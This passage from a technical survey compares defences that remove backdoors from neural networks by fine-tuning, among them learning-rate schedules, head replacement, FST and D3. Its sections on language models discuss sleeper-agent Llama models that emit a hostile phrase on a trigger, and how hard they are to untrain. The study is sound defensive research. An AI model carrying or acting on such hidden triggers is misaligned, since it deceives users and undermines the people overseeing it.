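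### A region where both losses are low

Loss measurements give a more direct view than feature plots. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned models with BadNets, WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA backdoors. They used all the clean images available, so that a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure. Then they followed a straight line from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned weights, and continued for the same distance again:

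θ(t) = θ_start + t × (θ_fine-tuned − θ_start), with t from 0 to 2

Here θ stands for all the weights. They calculated the clean loss and the backdoor loss at points along the line. The backdoor loss is low when the network gives triggered images the target label.

Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell while the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets, so fine-tuning had ended in a region where both losses were low. Just beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially for several attacks and the ASR fell, with little harm to the clean loss. Fine-tuning had moved the model in a useful direction, but not far enough.

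WaNet survived fine-tuning on all the clean images, yet Zhu and colleagues had reduced it to 1.26% with 2,500 images and the same type of network. The idea of a low-loss region can describe both results, but it doesn't explain why they differ.

Wei and colleagues offer a short derivation of why distance should help. They assume that the backdoored weights are already at a minimum of the backdoor loss, so its gradient there is zero. A second-order approximation then gives

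rise in backdoor loss ≈ (t²/2) × dᵀHd

where d is the move that fine-tuning made and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss. On this estimate, going twice as far quadruples the rise.

The argument has two weak points. First, training on poisoned data minimises the combined loss on clean and poisoned images, so the two gradients may cancel at the end of training without either being zero. Second, dᵀHd is only guaranteed to be non-negative at a minimum, so it can be zero. The weights could then move a long way with little change in the loss, and the model could keep its backdoor. Moving the weights far therefore doesn't guarantee removal, although D3, the repair that Wei and colleagues propose, works by pushing them away from their starting values.

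Research on misleading cues in general supports the idea that fine-tuning rarely leaves a region of weight space. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 models on images with a small box whose position indicated the label. The box works much like a trigger, except that it indicates the correct label. Every straight path through weight space between a model that relied on the box and one trained without it passed through high loss.

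Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, often ends at a point connected to the start by a straight low-loss path. Lubana and colleagues conclude from this that fine-tuning on clean data may leave a model relying on the box. This doesn't strictly follow from their theory, which implies that two models with a barrier between them use different cues, but not that models without a barrier use the same ones.

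*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found large error barriers between backdoored models and the models that several other, stronger defences had produced from them. But a repair doesn't seem to have to cross a barrier in clean loss, since in Wei and colleagues' experiment the ASR fell while the clean loss barely changed.

### The angle between clean and backdoor training

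Distance matters less if the direction is wrong. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a first-order formula for the effect of one clean training step:

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (G_bd · G_cl)

G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and G_cl is the gradient of the clean loss. If they point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, and a training step on clean data raises the backdoor loss, which weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the step does not change the backdoor. If they point in partly the same direction, the step strengthens it. Two papers on attacks, *BadCLIP++* (2026) and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), also identify aligned gradients as a condition under which backdoors survive.

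The best-known theory concerns right angles. In 2024, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, split the training of a backdoored model into two stages. Their CIFAR-10 networks learned the trigger within about ten epochs and the ordinary classes more gradually. If θ_b is the set of weights after the backdoor stage and θ_c the set after the clean stage, a linear approximation of the network gives

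f(x, θ_c) = f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b)

If the gradient ∇f for every triggered image is orthogonal to the total change from θ_b to θ_c, the last term is zero and clean training leaves the model's output on triggered images unchanged.

The proof is short because the assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, so the result's usefulness depends largely on whether real backdoors satisfy that assumption. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) lists the analysis among those that give no bound on attack success.

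Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between the average clean gradient and the average backdoor gradient for 13 attacks on CIFAR-10. It ranged from about 43° to 79°. Following earlier work, they treat about 70° as orthogonal in a deep network. That standard is generous, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions would almost always be very close to 90° apart. At 70°, the clean gradient's component along the backdoor gradient is still about a third of the clean gradient's length.

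They then tested several defences. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the network. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the model using a second copy as a guide. The table also includes their linearity score, which measures how well a straight-line fit predicts the behaviour of the neurons that carry the backdoor, with 1 being a perfect fit.

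| Attack | Angle | Linearity | ASR after fine-pruning | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.79° | 0.99 | 1.51% | 0.87% |
| LIRA (a network generates the trigger) | 72.78° | 1.00 | 60.37% | 100.00% |
| Blended | 72.63° | 1.00 | 5.93% | 2.22% |
| SIG | 72.16° | 0.77 | 79.08% | 96.47% |
| WaNet | 65.44° | 0.82 | 1.86% | 1.31% |
| Reflection (a faint reflection in the image) | 61.03° | 0.88 | 99.87% | 99.01% |
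| Composite (a combination of ordinary features) | 42.95° | 0.68 | 91.27% | 93.89% |

The theorem implies that BadNets should be among the hardest backdoors for clean training to disturb, but it is one of the easiest for these defences to remove. The two attacks with the smallest angles are among the hardest to remove. Both findings can be true, because clean training may do little damage to a backdoor with its own separate set of neurons, while fine-pruning, which targets such neurons, may remove it easily. Neither defence in the table is plain fine-tuning, so the results don't test the theorem directly.

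The angle is also a weak predictor of whether a defence will work, except at the extremes. Fine-pruning and NAD fail on the same four of the 13 attacks, two of the seven with angles above 70° and two of the six with angles below 70°. Considering linearity as well doesn't make the prediction reliable, because LIRA has a perfect linearity score and survives both defences.

The angle also can't explain why light poisoning makes backdoors harder to remove by fine-tuning. For a patch trigger, Zhang and colleagues measured an angle of 77.88° at 1% poisoning and 78.99° at 10%. Fine-pruning and NAD also worked about equally well at both rates. If low poisoning entangles the clean and backdoor features, as Min and colleagues propose, the entanglement barely affects the angle.

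Zhan and colleagues tested clean training more directly in language models. They planted backdoors in three coding models, with about 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, then trained the models on 3,000 batches of clean examples. Before this training, they used separate clean data to measure how much of the clean gradient lay along the backdoor gradient. The value was negative in every model, so the formula predicted that clean training would weaken the backdoors. The ASR fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively.

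The model with the least negative value kept the most of its backdoor. It also had the strongest backdoor initially, so comparing these three models doesn't separate the two influences. Zhan and colleagues therefore compared variants of one backdoored model whose gradients were almost at right angles. After clean training, the ASR was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest. Gradients that start almost at right angles therefore don't guarantee that a backdoor survives. The formula describes a single small step, and the gradients can change direction over thousands of steps.

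The image results also give reason not to take the formula at face value. All of Zhang and colleagues' angles are below 90°, so the formula implies that a clean step slightly strengthens every one of those backdoors. Yet plain fine-tuning removes one of them, BadNets at 10% poisoning.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Zhu and colleagues of 2023) use the geometry to state a condition for complete removal. They require the repaired model to match a clean model on both ordinary and triggered images. In the linear approximation, the repair must then directly oppose the change that planted the backdoor, while staying at right angles to what the model learned from clean data.

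Plain fine-tuning isn't designed to remove the trigger link, since it follows only the gradient from clean data. Where the clean and backdoor directions overlap, removing the link also conflicts with preserving clean accuracy, so a repair may have to give up some of that accuracy. The derivation assumes the two directions are nearly at right angles, so it is least reliable for attacks where they overlap most.

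### Where the accounts disagree

The explanations based on small gradients and the low-loss region are compatible, and may describe the same phenomenon. When the gradients are small, fine-tuning ends near its starting point, where the backdoor still works. Tangled features could explain why lightly poisoned models have a low-loss region where the backdoor survives, since preserving the target class would also preserve the backdoor.

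Strict orthogonality fits less well, because Wei and colleagues weakened backdoors by moving the weights further in the same direction as clean training. If that direction were exactly at right angles to the backdoor, moving further would have had no effect on it, at least in the linear approximation.

| Account | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Small gradients on familiar images | Unseen trusted images should make repairs easier | Mixed; Min and colleagues used unseen images and still failed at 1% poisoning |
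| Tangled features | A new head on the frozen extractor should still obey the trigger | t-SNE plots of one attack, plus failed linear probing on four |
| Low-loss region | A longer move in the same direction should weaken the backdoor | Measured losses support it in Wei and colleagues |
| Strict orthogonality | A longer move in the same direction should change nothing | The same measurements count against it |

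Only the claims about where triggered images lie in feature space depend on two-dimensional plots. The low-loss region explanation has the most direct support for image models, although that support comes from four attacks on one type of network. It is also easy to test. If it is correct, larger steps should remove backdoors that smaller steps leave in place, even with the same clean images and loss.

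## Raising the learning rate

Sha and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning at several learning rates in 2022, two years before Wei and colleagues traced the region where both losses stay low. At a small rate, the backdoor still worked after 100 epochs. Raising the rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 weakened it gradually over 100 epochs, and a rate of 0.1 removed it within one. Higher rates also reduced accuracy, so the team designed super-fine-tuning, a schedule that alternates between high and low rates.

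### What a larger step changes

A higher learning rate could help simply by moving the weights further. With batches of 256, an epoch on the CIFAR-10 training set has 196 steps. Summed over those steps, a rate of 0.1 gives 19.6, the same total as 100 epochs at 0.001. If the gradients were equally large, the weights could move equally far in both runs. The sweep roughly fits this explanation, since a rate of 0.001 slowly produced the same effect that 0.1 produced at once.

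A higher rate also limits where training can settle. Near a minimum of the loss, in a direction where the loss has curvature h, one step of plain gradient descent gives

new distance from the minimum = (1 − ηh) × old distance

where η is the learning rate. If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots and lands further away than the last. At a rate of 0.001, training can settle in valleys with a curvature of up to 2,000, but at 0.1 the limit is 20. A model that sits still in a narrow valley at the low rate may therefore leave it at the high one. Its loss then rises, and even familiar images produce large gradients again.

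The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes versions of the language model Llama-3.3-70B that repeat a hostile phrase in response to a trigger. Training them to talk like a pirate removed that response in under 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many steps at 0.0001. If only the distance the weights move mattered, the lower rate would have needed about three times as many steps, so the result suggests that something else matters too.

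Neither effect changes a weight like v in the earlier toy model, and weight decay would shrink v by only about 1% in one epoch at a learning rate of 0.1. The backdoors that disappeared within an epoch must have depended on weights that the network also uses for clean images.

### The super-fine-tuning schedule

For about the first ten epochs of the schedule, the learning rate rises linearly from 0.0003 to 0.1, drops back and rises again. The steps at high rates are meant to break the backdoor, and the steps at low rates are meant to preserve accuracy. For the remaining epochs, the rate cycles between 0.0003 and only 0.001, which is meant to reduce overfitting. The idea of cycling the rate comes from work on super-convergence, which found that it can speed up ordinary training.

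Sha and colleagues set the number of iterations to 500. If that is the length of one full swing, and the rise and fall take equally long, the schedule looks like this:

| Step within a swing | Rate in the first phase | Rate in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 125 | 0.050 | 0.00065 |
| 250 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 375 | 0.050 | 0.00065 |
| 500 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

On this reading, a swing on the full CIFAR-10 training set lasts about two and a half epochs, and about four swings fit in the first phase.

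### Results with the whole training set

The main experiments used PreAct-ResNet18 and five attacks: BadNets, Blended, LF, Input-aware and WaNet. For models used as is, the trusted data were a clean copy of the entire training set. Super-fine-tuning greatly reduced the ASR of all five attacks and mostly preserved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the Blended attack's ASR from 99.8% to 8.1%, with a final accuracy of about 93.7%. Plain fine-tuning had barely weakened that backdoor.

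Raising the learning rate also worked better than plain fine-tuning on models moved to a new task. For the BadNets model that went from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 94.5% to 9.6% within three epochs, while plain fine-tuning only lowered it to 22.1% after 100. Accuracy also recovered faster for a model with an Input-aware backdoor and the same change of task, reaching 79.8% after one epoch and 93.7% after 100, compared with 67.8% and 89.8% for plain fine-tuning.

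Sha and colleagues report a computing time of 0.089 GPU hours, a little over five minutes on one GPU. On a CIFAR-100 model backdoored with BadNets, super-fine-tuning took 0.147 GPU hours and Neural Cleanse took 0.997.

The paper treats the remaining 8.1% ASR for Blended as consistent with chance. That would make sense if the count included images that already belong to the target class. But the paper also reports an ASR of 0.9% for a repaired BadNets model with 93.2% accuracy, which is hard to reach with such a count. If the count excludes those images, a clean model with evenly spread errors would score about 1%, so some of the Blended backdoor probably survived. Elsewhere the paper gives 6.9% and 7.3% for BadNets, so the remaining ASR seems to vary between runs or stopping points.

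### Less data needs a higher peak

With 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set, super-fine-tuning still reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of Blended to 4.4%. With 10% it failed, leaving an ASR of 95.4%. Raising the first learning-rate peak from 0.1 to 0.3 made it work again, but accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.1%. On CIFAR-100, also with 10% of the training set, the higher peak reduced Blended's ASR from 98.8% to 0.4%.

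A drop from 10,000 images to 5,000 seems too small to turn a near-complete repair into a near-complete failure. The number of steps may explain it. An epoch on fewer images contains fewer steps, so unless Sha and colleagues lengthened the run to compensate, the first phase shrank along with the data. The table assumes ten epochs, batches of 256 and an average rate of half the peak:

| Trusted images | Peak rate | Steps in the first phase | Steps × average rate | Blended on CIFAR-10 |
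|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 1,960 | 98 | 8.1% ASR |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 400 | 20 | 4.4% ASR |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 200 | 10 | 95.4% ASR |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 200 | 30 | Removed |

Only the run with the smallest total failed to remove the backdoor. If a swing really lasts 500 steps, that run would also have ended its first phase before the rate reached 0.1. More swings over the same 5,000 images might then have removed the backdoor without the higher peak rate, which reduces accuracy. Nobody seems to have published that experiment, though it would take little compute.

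### Is fine-tuning all one needs?

Sha and colleagues make a good case that backdoors can be removed by a simple method. Theirs changes only the learning rate of ordinary training and doesn't require guessing the trigger. It worked on LF and Input-aware, two attacks that plain fine-tuning handled badly in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Of the other defences Sha and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, only Neural Cleanse also removed Blended, but it missed Input-aware, LF and WaNet.

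However, these experiments give the defender a clean copy of the whole training set, which weakens the case for super-fine-tuning because the defender could safely train a new model instead. At the speed of the paper's plain fine-tuning runs, 200 epochs of new training would take about 1.2 GPU hours. Super-fine-tuning saves most of that time, and it would save far more on a large network. The runs with 10% and 20% of the data better represent a defender who needs to repair the suspect model.

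All of the attacks also had a poisoning rate of 10%, where backdoors are often easier to remove. Min and colleagues tried higher learning rates on lightly poisoned models and found only a slight improvement, on the Blended attack, while accuracy fell by more than they would accept. This result is often the first objection to the claim in the title of Sha and colleagues' paper. But Min and colleagues had 1,000 trusted images, and their highest rate for full fine-tuning was 0.03, less than a third of Sha and colleagues' peak. Their result shows that a modest increase isn't enough to make plain fine-tuning work when clean data are scarce, but they didn't test a peak of 0.1 followed by a low-rate phase at 1% poisoning.

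The learning rate used in the original training may matter as much as the poisoning rate. Sha and colleagues trained their backdoored models at 0.001 and raised the rate to a peak of 0.1 during fine-tuning, 100 times the original. Min and colleagues started training most of their CIFAR-10 models at 0.1. Those models had already been trained on the poisoned images at a rate as high as any in super-fine-tuning, so using that rate again may disturb their weights less.

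The way a model was trained also affects how much accuracy it appears to lose during repair. When Xu and colleagues changed only the training schedule of their nearly unpoisoned WaNet models, so that the learning rate fell during training, fine-tuning and the two related repairs lowered accuracy by 0.78 points on average instead of raising it. Sha and colleagues' models, trained for 200 epochs at a constant rate of 0.001, may also have had room to improve, so the small accuracy losses in their experiments may understate the loss for a well-trained model.

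### Other tests of high rates

No later study appears to have rerun the exact schedule. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind the SSBA attack, published the closest test six months earlier in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*. They studied models whose owners regularly fine-tune them as the incoming data change. They poisoned a small ResNet once, then updated it up to 15 times on clean images whose colours drifted a little further each time. They counted a backdoor as surviving as long as it worked on more than half of triggered images.

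A constant learning rate of 0.5 removed every backdoor, but CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 92% to 60% after 15 updates. A second schedule raised the rate from zero to 0.5 and lowered it back to zero within each update. This usually removed the backdoor within one update, and accuracy stayed at 91%. Both schedules reached the same peak, so most of the accuracy loss under the first came from staying at the high rate. This supports the reasoning behind super-fine-tuning, though one rise and fall per update was enough here.

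Li and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate, which makes their experiment the best evidence that high learning rates can work on lightly poisoned models. The evidence is limited because they counted a backdoor as removed even if it still worked on 40% of images. They also updated the model on images it had not been trained on, some from a large reserve of held-back training data.

Their theory is less useful than their experiment. They prove that fine-tuning on clean data brings a poisoned model within a distance ε of the clean one after

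αγ_p / (ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b)) steps

where α is the poisoning rate, γ_p limits how sharply the poison loss curves, and σ_p and σ_b are the least curvature of the poison loss and the clean loss. The learning rate has to start high and fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number. The proof assumes that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction and so has a single minimum. The weight v breaks that assumption, because the clean loss is flat in its direction. If σ_p equals σ_b, the formula also implies that a model with 1% poisoning needs a tenth as many steps as one with 10%. In their own experiments, backdoors often lasted longer at the lower poisoning rates, and heavy poisoning made them disappear sooner.

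Two later studies varied the rate in other settings. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (2024) tested four rates in the fine-tuning step of its own defence, on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning and 5% trusted data. A rate of 0.001 left the Blended and LF backdoors in place, 0.1 badly damaged accuracy, and 0.01 gave the best balance between removing backdoors and preserving accuracy. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. Raising the honest participants' rate from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced how long a backdoor lasted by up to 79.8%. A rate of 0.2 also reduced it considerably, with about the same accuracy as 0.05.

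Sometimes fine-tuning cannot remove a backdoor without also damaging normal performance. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, planted backdoors in world models, which are learned simulators that a robot controller uses to plan its actions. Moderate fine-tuning preserved normal control but left the triggered failure intact. Aggressive fine-tuning removed the failure only after it had substantially degraded normal control.

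### Transformers

Researchers saw the effect in transformers, the networks behind language models, before Sha and colleagues published. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) reports that raising the learning rate significantly lowered the ASR of backdoored versions of BERT, an early language model, on three language tasks, with some risk to clean accuracy. People normally fine-tune BERT at 0.00002 to 0.00005. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), two standard attacks began to weaken at 0.00005 and worked less than half the time at 0.00007. Above 0.0001, the model no longer learned the new task properly. That left a narrow useful range, and the paper's own attack, which plants the backdoor layer by layer, survived throughout it.

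Newer work is consistent with this, though it did not test the schedule itself. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that, for methods that train only a small number of weights, the learning rate was the only setting with a pronounced effect on the ASR. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training one known backdoor out of Llama-3.1-8B weakened others more at higher learning rates.

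Raising the learning rate can fail to remove a backdoor cleanly. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a Llama-3.1-8B model whose backdoor survived ordinary instruction training at a learning rate of 0.00005, even though every weight could change. Pirate training at the same rate cut the triggered response to about 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%. A higher rate is still worth trying on transformers, but nobody has shown that alternating between high and low rates repairs them as cleanly as Sha and colleagues found it did small image networks.

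### Choosing a peak rate

For a small image network trained with ordinary gradient descent, 0.1 is a reasonable peak learning rate to try first if the defender has at least 10,000 trusted images. Comparing the peak with the original training rate, if known, is useful because a lower peak may not move the weights far enough from where the larger steps left them. These numbers don't carry over to other networks or optimisers, and a peak of 0.1 would make a BERT model useless.

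The defender should hold out some trusted images and track accuracy on them as the learning rate rises and falls in each cycle. If the training loss stays near zero and held-out accuracy doesn't dip even at the peak rate, the weights have probably stayed close to where they began, and the rate is too low. The rate is too high if the loss grows without limit, or if held-out accuracy hasn't recovered after several epochs near the base rate. High accuracy on the fine-tuning images means little, since a network can memorise a few thousand of them.

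Accuracy can dip and then recover while the backdoor remains intact, even though a working schedule should produce the same pattern. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that lowered a small image network's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 74.1%. One epoch of fine-tuning on about 500 images at a learning rate of 0.01 raised it to 79.1%, close to the clean model's 80.2%, but the attack success rate stayed above 99% for all 20 epochs.

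Some of the lost accuracy is unrelated to the backdoor. Xu and colleagues suggest running the same repair on a clean model with the same design and training recipe, to measure how much accuracy the repair alone removes. When they did this with fine-pruning, accuracy fell by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. A defender can also use the clean model to rule out peak learning rates that would ruin any model, before trying them on the suspect one.

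With around 5,000 images, adding swings in the learning rate is worth trying before raising the peak to 0.3, since the higher peak lowered accuracy by nearly four points. Extra epochs may not be enough, because Li and colleagues found them inefficient and unstable for removing backdoors compared with a higher rate. With 2,500 images or fewer, the defender has little room to raise the rate, because 0.1 already did serious damage at that size in the 2024 tests.

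## Replacing the classifier head and forcing features to shift

When a defender has too few trusted images to use a high learning rate, they can still force large changes by replacing the classifier head with a random one, as Min and colleagues did. A CIFAR-10 model with a random head mislabels about nine images in ten, and its loss starts near 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Even images the old model had fitted almost perfectly then produce large gradients again, without a high learning rate.

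### Two ways to use a new head

The obvious opposite of linear probing is to freeze the old head and train only the feature extractor. Min and colleagues found that this changes the features too little. The old features already give a low loss with the old head, so the extractor has little reason to leave them. They therefore filled the head with random weights first, and tried two versions:

- FE-tuning freezes the random head and trains only the extractor.
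- FT-init trains the random head and the extractor together.

Both run for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. These are the averages over BadNets, Blended, SSBA and the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, at 1% and 0.5% poisoning:

| Repair | Head | Extractor | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Old | Old | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| Linear probing | Old, then trained | Frozen | 94.35% | 90.91% |
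| Plain fine-tuning | Old, then trained | Trained | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| FT-init | Random, then trained | Trained | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| FE-tuning | Random, frozen | Trained | 91.81% | 15.11% |

FE-tuning removes most of the backdoors but lowers accuracy by almost three points. The frozen head assigns each class a random direction in feature space, so the extractor has to move every class's features to a new direction. Random directions are unlikely to be the best ones for telling the classes apart, which probably explains the loss of accuracy. In FT-init the head can adapt to the existing features, so the extractor doesn't have to change as much. This preserves accuracy but leaves more of the backdoor in place.

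Most of the attack success that remains after FE-tuning comes from the label-consistent attack. Its ASR was still 64.97% at 1% poisoning and 22.22% at 0.5%, while ASR on the other six models averaged under 6%.

FT-init's new head has never trained on a triggered image, yet in several models it still assigns most of them to the attacker's class. With BadNets at 0.5% poisoning, the attack still worked on 79.32% of triggered images after FT-init. The old head can't be responsible for that, so the extractor must be giving triggered images features that resemble the target class. This is better evidence of tangled features than the t-SNE plots. It comes close to the missing test, which would train a new head on a frozen extractor, but FT-init also changes the extractor.

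Adapting a downloaded classifier to a new task is very similar to FT-init, so the residual backdoor effect that Sha and colleagues found after such transfers is less surprising.

### Road signs defeat both

On the German road signs, the average attack success rate (ASR) across 16 models was 43.87% after FE-tuning and 67.04% after FT-init. Both methods barely reduced the ASR of the Blended attack at 5% poisoning, which was 96.10% after FE-tuning and 98.19% after FT-init. Their results differed sharply on BadNets at 1% poisoning, where FE-tuning cut the ASR to 0.02% and FT-init left it at 99.88%.

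FT-init even strengthened some backdoors. The attack success rate rose for all three SIG models, from 49.25% to 63.37% for the weakest backdoor and from 63.87% to 93.14% for another. FE-tuning cut the accuracy of the three WaNet models from 96% or 97% to between 81% and 86%.

Running either method for longer doesn't help on this dataset. Min and colleagues saw the ASR rise again with more epochs, and they suggest that the model gradually recovers its old backdoor features. Nothing in either method prevents this. The new head starts far from the old one, but in FT-init it can drift back, and the old features still classify clean signs well.

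### Feature shift tuning

Feature shift tuning, or FST, adds a penalty for drifting back. If θ stands for the extractor's weights and w for the head's, FST solves

minimise over θ and w: clean loss + α⟨w, w_original⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_original‖

The second term is the inner product of the new and old heads, which is the sum of each new weight times the old weight in the same position. It is large when the heads point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. α sets how much this term counts relative to the clean loss. The last condition keeps the head at its original overall size. Without it, the penalty could fall without limit as the weights grew.

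Ideally the penalty would separate triggered features from clean ones directly, but a defender without the trigger can't compute triggered features. Min and colleagues instead use the old head, which the defender has, as a stand-in for the features the backdoored model relied on.

The procedure takes only a few more lines of code than plain fine-tuning:

1. Keep the backdoored extractor, store the old head and put random weights in its place.
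2. Draw a batch of trusted images and compute the gradient of the clean loss for the extractor and the head.
3. Add α × w_original to the head's gradient.
4. Take an ordinary step on all weights.
5. Rescale the head to the norm of the old one.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the planned number of epochs is over.

The penalty changes the head's weights, and the extractor then has to change its features to fit the new head. This effect on the extractor is indirect, because the penalty adds no term to the extractor's gradient.

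On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used α = 0.2, a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and ten epochs. With 1,000 images in batches of 128, the ten epochs take only 80 steps. For road signs, they used α = 0.1 and 15 epochs.

### The penalty in numbers

Take a head with just two weights for the class "aeroplane". In the backdoored model, the weight on an ordinary aeroplane feature is 3 and the weight on a trigger feature is 4, so the norm is 5. Here are some other weights with the same norm, and their penalties at α = 0.2:

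| New weights (aeroplane, trigger) | Inner product with (3, 4) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 9 + 16 = 25 | 5.0 |
| (5, 0) | 15 + 0 = 15 | 3.0 |
| (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0.0 |
| (3, −4) | 9 − 16 = −7 | −1.4 |
| (−3, −4) | −9 − 16 = −25 | −5.0 |

The last row has the lowest penalty, but with the current features it would make the network less likely to label aeroplanes correctly, and the clean loss would rise sharply. The fourth row keeps the aeroplane weight and reverses the trigger weight, which doesn't raise the clean loss because clean images don't contain the trigger. The penalty applies to both weights, whether or not they belong to the backdoor, and the clean loss counteracts it only for the aeroplane weight.

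If features stayed fixed like this, FT-init would already be enough, because nothing would lead a new random head to connect the trigger with aeroplanes. In a real lightly poisoned model the two features overlap, so the extractor has to change as well. Fine-tuning on the trusted images changes how it represents aeroplanes and trucks, but those images include no trucks with a trigger. When the features of aeroplanes shift to a new direction, those of a triggered truck follow only to the extent that the trigger uses the same filters as real aeroplanes. This plausibly explains why triggered trucks separate from real aeroplanes, though Min and colleagues show the separation only in t-SNE plots.

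Suppose the random head starts at (4, −3). The penalty's gradient is 0.2 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8), so one step at a learning rate of 0.01 gives (3.994, −3.008). The inner product falls from 0 to −0.05, and rescaling changes almost nothing. Momentum makes repeated steps in the same direction about ten times as large. Over 80 steps at that rate, the penalty alone would turn the head from 90° to roughly 150° away from the old one, but the clean loss will stop it before it gets that far.

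The same calculation gives a very different result for Tiny ImageNet, where α and the learning rate were both 0.001. Even over 15 epochs, the penalty would rotate the head by only a degree or two, so FST there is close to FT-init with a fixed norm.

### Results of feature shift tuning

The tests cover up to six standard attacks per dataset, mostly at 5%, 1% and 0.5% poisoning, plus the Adaptive-Blend attack on CIFAR-10 and road signs. The road-sign and CIFAR-10 models are ResNet-18 networks. The other two columns use a Swin Transformer, a larger network already trained on ImageNet. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then average ASR:

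| Repair | CIFAR-10 | Road signs | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.06 / 87.81 | 97.40 / 82.13 | 85.22 / 95.41 | 85.44 / 87.40 |
| FE-tuning | 91.50 / 11.75 | 95.19 / 43.87 | 71.51 / 0.01 | 72.26 / 0.33 |
| FT-init | 93.43 / 43.90 | 97.29 / 67.04 | 80.38 / 1.90 | 80.25 / 0.38 |
| FST | 93.07 / 0.52 | 96.17 / 0.41 | 79.67 / 0.19 | 80.01 / 0.34 |

On the two small-network datasets, FST is far better than either simple variant. Its highest ASR there is 3.24%, for the Blended attack on road signs. Accuracy falls by about one point on average, though one road-sign model attacked with BadNets loses almost five points.

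On the pretrained transformers, by contrast, FT-init does nearly as well as FST, as expected from the tiny value of α, and both lower accuracy by about five points. Most of the defense's effect on these models therefore comes from the new head. These backdoors may also be shallower than ones learned from scratch, because the attacker planted them by fine-tuning a clean pretrained model for ten epochs.

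Adaptive-Blend is a harder test of the reasoning behind FST. The attacker poisons only 0.3% of the images and adds the trigger to another 0.3% without changing their labels, which makes triggered images harder to separate from ordinary ones in feature space. FST cut the ASR from 83.03% to 1.37% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.43% to 0.68% on road signs, while FT-init left it at 48.67% and 69.49%. FST did slightly worse against a related patch attack. With 450 correctly labelled triggered images, 5.42% of the attacks still worked and accuracy fell by about three points.

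In another test, the attacker controlled the training and used a second network to make triggered and clean features look alike. After FST, the ASR was below 1% in all six models, but five lost around two points of accuracy.

Both additions to FT-init seem to matter. When Min and colleagues raised α from 0 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the ASR of BadNets and Blended quickly fell below 5%, and raising it further changed little. Fixing the norm made training steadier and let accuracy recover in fewer epochs.

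FST's success can depend on which layers are treated as the head. VGG19-BN ends in several linear layers, and FST failed when applied only to the last one. Applying the penalty to all of them lowered the average ASR to 6.18%, still much worse than on the ResNet models. A defender could not tell from clean accuracy whether the backdoor remained. It is also unclear how to choose α for a new dataset, since the published values differ by a factor of 200 and the sensitivity test covers only CIFAR-10.

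### Distance-Driven Detoxification

Wei and colleagues reached a similar method from the loss measurements described earlier, in which a longer move in the same direction weakened the backdoor. Their repair, Distance-Driven Detoxification or D3, makes the move as long as clean accuracy allows:

maximise distance(θ, θ_start), subject to clean loss ≤ ε

Taken literally, this has some problems. Moving all the weights far away on a few thousand images would lead to overfitting, so D3 measures the distance only for selected layers, by default the linear ones. A model could also gain distance by multiplying its last layer by a large number, which leaves every predicted label unchanged. D3 therefore holds the norm of the selected weights fixed. And since a strict limit on the loss is expensive to enforce, it uses a penalty:

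minimise −distance(θ_s, θ_start,s) + λ × max(0, clean loss − ε)

The subscript s marks the selected layers. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between new and old weights. With the default ε = 0.1, the second term is zero and only distance affects the objective as long as the model gives the right label a typical probability of at least about 90%. Once the loss exceeds ε, each extra 0.1 of loss offsets one unit of distance at λ = 10. After each step, the algorithm rescales the selected weights to their original norm.

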